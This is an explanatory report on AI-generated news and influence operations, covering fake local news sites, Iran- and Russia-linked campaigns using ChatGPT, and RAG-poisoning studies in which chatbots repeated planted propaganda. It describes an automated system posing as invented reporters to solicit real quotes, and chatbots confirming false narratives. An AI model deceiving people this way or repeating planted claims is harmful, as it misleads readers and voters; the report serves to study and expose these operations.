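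The sites translate articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or use a language model to paraphrase journalists' work. Investigators can look for this copying and for invented bylines, since a site with both is unlikely to employ reporters. Because the search began with Google's alerts rather than a random sample of the web, it gives a minimum number of machine-written French news sites, but not the share of all French news sites that are machine-written.

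According to Jordaan, fewer than 300 operators run most of these sites, an average of at least 25 each. The operators use link farms, groups of sites that link to one another to rank higher in search results. They also try to get into Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, and into the answers of AI search services. Visits bring in advertising money, and Jordaan reports that AI-generated fake news reaches millions of people and earns significant sums.

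The figure of 15,000 counts sites that publish machine-written news, whether or not the news is false. A competent paraphrase of an accurate Euronews report, for example, is also accurate. But site owners earn as much from a visitor who reads a false article as from one who reads a true one, so they have little reason to pay anyone to check the articles, and sensational inventions may attract more visitors. These sites therefore probably publish some falsehoods, both accidental and deliberate, but the figure doesn't measure how many.

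### Imitation local newspapers

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a reporter asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, the chatbot named the Democrat Sean McCann as having the "Most detailed published affordability plan". It cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon.

The Beacon's source code, which search software reads but visitors don't normally see, describes the site as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR investigation, found that the site had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The digital security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 sites in the same group. Ten each promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives, and the others promoted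 candidates, mostly Democrats, for various offices.

NPR could not find or reach the operators. The House Democrats' campaign organisation denied involvement, and JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom one of the sites promoted, did not know who was behind it.

An article about McCann's record as a state legislator might contain few factual errors, but it is a political advertisement deceptively presented as independent reporting. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told Huo that it was natural for campaigns to tailor their messages to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet went too far.

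The operators hardly needed a language model to write the stories, since one person could write 16 in a week or two. AI matters more in this case for how the stories were distributed. Few people in Kalamazoo would have had a reason to visit an unknown site, but some voters were asking ChatGPT about the election. Other companies' products handled the sites differently, and Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting them.

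The Wire by Acutus, another American site, automated much more of its work. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a system that drafted and reviewed stories, and used the names of invented reporters to ask real people for quotations. (A super PAC is a political group that can raise unlimited sums for US campaigns.) The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, and a detector classified 69% of them as entirely machine-generated.

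One of the interview requests exposed the site. Its recipient became suspicious because the questions were loaded and the "reporter" offered only a written exchange. The recipient passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, an AI safety non-profit. Johnston ran the email through a detector and then investigated the site.

GPT-2 invented the people it quoted, so readers could detect its fake news by looking those people up. This check fails when a program collects real quotations from real people, who are then deceived along with the readers.

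### Articles placed in real publications

In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, printed a column on what the war with Iran would cost Americans. The byline was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer, but the operators of an Iran-linked campaign had invented him and six other journalists.

OpenAI exposed the campaign, which it calls "Bogus Bylines", on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The company connected the articles to ChatGPT accounts whose users were preparing them. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), these users typed their instructions in Persian and hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a company that runs opinion campaigns for paying clients, but could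 not identify the company.

Other evidence came from social media. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram listed the Hoskins account as being in Iran and that X showed it connecting through a "West Asia" version of its app. Another invented writer, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign.

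In *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, Mina (2026) reports that the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to compare the draft with a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, and once the operators had approved them, it wrote an email offering the article to the editor. It also wrote Harrison's professional biography. An editor who looked up one of these writers might have found earlier articles and several social media profiles that seemed to confirm each other.

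The Florida newspaper got its column from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had sent it material for years. *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Washington Post's reporting, includes an explanation from the newspaper's publisher, David Adlerstein. He seldom ran PeaceVoice's columns in his very conservative area, but considered this one thoughtful and free of harsh attacks on Donald Trump. He did not check who Hoskins was because he knew PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice had not known who Hoskins was either, and has since tightened its existing ban on AI-written submissions.

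OpenAI found almost 100 articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The Straits Times quotes OpenAI as counting "roughly a dozen" outlets, while Сизов gives at least 20. Some articles reached several publications through syndication, which may explain part of the difference. Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 of the articles.

One outlet that shared the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook, and Middle East Monitor and the American site Daily Kos together had more than three million. The articles probably had far fewer readers, because a typical post reaches only a fraction of a page's followers, and fewer still open the link.

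The same operators also posted comments on social media in Persian and English, often minutes apart. They directed more than two dozen series of hostile replies at Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Iran Journal reports that most comments got only a few likes, many of them from the campaign's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators measured success by views of the posts they had replied to, which OpenAI called misleading. A firm that sells influence has an obvious reason to measure it this way, so investigators can't rely on such reports.

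OpenAI had blocked all the accounts by August 2026, but the Florida column appeared in September and the latest article in October. The operators may have sent finished drafts to editors before losing access, or they may have switched to another model.

Mina points out that the articles' arguments were not necessarily false, and that someone could sincerely make the same criticisms of American policy. An editor could check every fact in such a column, approve it, and still mislead readers about its origin. In this campaign, ChatGPT helped with English, formatting and correspondence, which an editor may notice before checking whether the claims are true. Daily Kos staff had less chance to notice anything because the Hoskins articles there appeared in a community section, where members publish without prior review.

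### Invented institutes

The International Burke Institute describes itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website, which dates from February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia had been promoting it.

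OpenAI's investigators found the website through social media posts that the company's models had generated. The users wrote their instructions in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They posted the results on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. One user also produced German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which regularly attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

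OpenAI examined 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the site. The site credited an article on the economic corridor between China and Pakistan to a professor at Nottingham, although Yunas Samad of Bradford University had written it for Cambridge University Press. It also credited a report on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

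Some of the other text seems to have been machine translated. One article refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans call a coalition of the red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. A modern language model would probably have found the right English phrase, so the operators were careful about language on social media but not on the site they were advertising.

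Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* also judges the reach modest. It adds that UNICEF denied being a partner, though the institute's website still listed it as one, and that the site stayed online after the exposure. The institute issued an angry statement that named no signatory. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian users were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

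Another Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", employed real people. It ran a think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, which worked to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics. The evidence suggests that the staff did not know they were working for a Russian group, but they seem to have produced most of the original content, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI called this its most complex case of a front organisation in two and a half years of such work.

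Both operations needed a steady supply of serious-looking text, which one copied and the other got people to write. A language model could have supplied it, as one did for DC Weekly, but the operators evidently had workable alternatives.

### Planted stories in chatbot answers

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software adds the text of relevant pages to the user's question, and the language model writes an answer based on both. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model recent information, but also any false claims on those pages.

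Researchers at the British think tank Demos use the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable. They analysed 3,000 answers from five models, looking for claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also financed the Internet Research Agency, created this Russian propaganda organisation, and the EU has imposed sanctions on it. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the results:

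| What the answer did with the foundation's claims | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Supported or strengthened them | about 1 in 6 |
| Used them without mentioning where they came from | 31% |
| Directly refuted them | 52% |

In one answer, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in a large cryptocurrency-mining network at state power plants, and cited the foundation as its source. Mistral replied that it took disinformation extremely seriously, and OpenAI said ChatGPT cites its sources and filters harmful content.

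These percentages cover only answers about one organisation's claims, so they don't show that half of what chatbots write about Ukraine is propaganda. How often ordinary users ask about these claims matters at least as much, and the test did not measure that. An answer that repeats a claim without saying where it came from is also less harmful if it treats the claim with caution.

An Armenian test gives more detail on how the wording of a question affects the answer. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026), the fact-checking unit of the news outlet CivilNet chose seven false or misleading narratives from the country's 2026 election campaign. For each narrative, it wrote a neutral question, a leading question and an instruction to argue for the claim. It put these to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and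 Claude in three languages, twice each, which gave 504 answers. Two language models scored the answers, and the fact-checkers then reviewed the scores.

Of the 168 answers to neutral questions, 12 (about 7%) contained direct propaganda. The rate was slightly lower for leading questions, at 4.2%, perhaps because a model can detect an openly false premise more easily. It rose to 53.3% when a model was told to play an analyst and argue the case.

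Eleven of the 12 failures on neutral questions concerned the narrative that famous foreign artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The narrative began in March 2026 with doctored videos of two rock singers. CivilNet debunked the videos, but months later the chatbots still confirmed the narrative in 11 of 24 answers to a neutral question. They failed in only one of 144 answers to neutral questions about the other six narratives.

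Planted text may not explain all 11 failures. Claude named the singer Serj Tankian as a critic of Pashinyan, and Gemini named two other artists, but Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such statements by any of them. The models may have picked up the general claim from the web and guessed the details, as language models do when asked for people's birthdays. They may even have guessed the whole answer, since a well-known artist could plausibly have criticised a prime minister.

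Some propagandists intend to influence chatbots. Leaked documents from 2026 on Russia's Social Design Agency describe a plan to create tens of thousands of clone websites, partly to get their content into the material language models draw on. Researchers estimate that the pro-Russian Pravda network publishes more than three million articles a year. This evidence shows intent and effort, but not how well the propaganda works. The test in Armenia suggests that most planted claims fail when someone asks a chatbot a neutral question, but that an occasional one succeeds very well.

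### Whether more text causes more harm

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful, and that a fairly small group of people, often with strong political views or a distrust of established news, read most of them. If someone has time for five partisan articles a day, it makes little difference whether the web offers 500 or 50,000. New false articles then compete mainly with older ones, so demand and distribution, rather than supply, limit how much false news people read.

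Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, reached a similar view in 2024 from the operations the company had disrupted. He told LAist that AI increased the operations' output and improved their translations but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the tool, but its later cases are mostly consistent with it.

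OpenAI rates such cases on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining the company. Its six levels describe how far an operation has spread. The lowest covers activity that stays within its original community on one platform, and the fourth covers operations that spread from social media to established news outlets.

| Activity | Output | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked articles under invented bylines | almost 100 articles | 4 |
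| International Burke Institute | a website and posts on five platforms | low end of 3 |
| Comments by the same Iran-linked operators | repeated comments, often minutes apart | 2 |
| False claims that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data | posts on X | 1 |

The last case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which found little or no engagement with most of the posts. The two Iran-linked rows make the best comparison, because the same people used the same chatbot for both. A hundred articles in publications with their own readers spread further than a stream of comments. But the scale measures where a message appeared and who passed it on, not how many people it convinced, so an article that an established outlet prints reaches the fourth level almost by definition, even if hardly anybody reads it.

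One of three replies to the argument from demand is that cheaply produced text helps a site look real even if few people read it, as DC Weekly's rewritten news did. But copied text serves the same purpose, as it did for the Burke Institute. A language model improves on copying mainly by giving the text a chosen slant and making its source harder to trace. OpenAI could identify 34 of the institute's articles as copies because the originals were online, and good paraphrasing would have made that much slower.

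Another reply is that the supply of articles on some subjects is limited. A false report about the US president competes with thousands of accurate ones, but few pages discuss affordability and the candidates in one Michigan district, and 16 stories were enough to influence the top of a chatbot's answer. A language model makes it easy to do the same in hundreds of districts, using each one's town names and local issues. For someone spreading fake news, this is a better use of automation than adding another thousand articles on a subject that every newspaper covers.

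Chatbots also weaken the assumption that people choose their sources. Simon, Altay and Mercier could reasonably expect people who don't want propaganda to avoid propaganda sites. But a person who asks a chatbot a neutral question doesn't choose which pages it reads, and may see only a confident summary. Someone looking for accurate information can therefore be given a false story. Even so, a single well-placed page may be enough to supply it, and the studies from Demos and CivilNet don't show that a network with three million articles does better than one with three thousand.

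The amount of fake news alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. Experiments have shown that people often accept a specific false claim after reading an article about it, but the Iran-linked campaign's comments suggest that large amounts of text may reach almost no readers. Extra text probably matters most where little else is written, such as in local politics, in smaller languages and on new questions.

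### Text compared with images and video

Fact-checkers now see a lot of AI-made video, audio and pictures. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, analysed 112 items of false information that AI had generated or altered. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026.

The study describes its sample as AI-generated videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. This list includes no written news reports, and its only text is chatbots' replies to users. The 112 items are therefore rather different from the Breakout cases above. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the average item got nearly 180,000 views, though a few very popular ones may account for most of the total. Typical posts about the Burke Institute got only a small number of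 views.

Full Fact judged that 94 of the items (84%) gave a substantively false or misleading impression, and that the other 18 were inaccurate only in some narrow way. Full Fact then used a model from earlier research to assess whether each item could contribute to particular kinds of harm, such as social unrest, financial loss through scams or damage to health. It found substantive potential for harm in 46 items (41%), and little or none in the other 66. These judgments don't show that any of the items actually caused harm.

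The study can't show how much AI fakery is text, because its authors chose a range of examples instead of a random sample. Text is also less likely to get into such a collection. If a video shows a politician saying something he or she never said, the video itself is the falsehood, and a fact-checker will look for signs of AI. A false article looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Fact-checkers can correct its claims without checking whether a model wrote it, and it then counts as ordinary misinformation.

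Text and video often reinforce each other. DC Weekly's Cartier story depended on a video, and the article gave people something to link to. In Armenia, doctored videos introduced a claim that chatbots were still repeating in writing months later. Counting each falsehood under a single medium would miss this.

### How the cases come to light

This section includes only cases that somebody detected. The companies that run the models find many of them because they can see users' instructions, which outsiders reading the output can't. Mina observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had access to the instructions, data and working methods behind recent operations connected with Iran. In one case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a user gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate the activist in private conversations.

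Each company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind these campaigns may use different models at different stages, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI could rule out its own models as the origin of the Burke Institute's articles, but it has no comparable records for other companies' models. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Publishing a case shows that a company is vigilant, but also that someone misused its product, so its interests could lead it to publish more cases or fewer.

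AI companies see even less of what operators do when they run a model on their own computers. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company whose internal documents were leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. According to the researchers, GoLaxy used an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among other tools, to create false online personas that adapt their messages to different audiences. It allegedly used them before Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. If they are genuine, the case became public only because of the leak.

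Undetected cases probably include the work of more careful operators, so the known cases may make machine-written propaganda look clumsier than it is. The recipient of a strange interview request exposed The Wire by Acutus, and OpenAI found the Burke Institute through posts written with OpenAI's own product. A propagandist who avoids both mistakes is harder to find. The known cases are probably more representative in audience size, since a false story that millions of people read also attracts journalists and fact-checkers.

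The overlap between investigators' findings could give a rough idea of how many campaigns they miss. If Meta found 20 campaigns and OpenAI found 30, with 10 on both lists, OpenAI would have found half of Meta's campaigns. If it also found half of all campaigns, the total would be about 60. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many appear in a second catch. The method requires complete lists of each company's findings and independent searches. Companies that share leads will find more of the same campaigns, which makes the estimated total too low. Both companies' investigations found the invented journalist Michael Harrison, but one shared name is far too little for an estimate.
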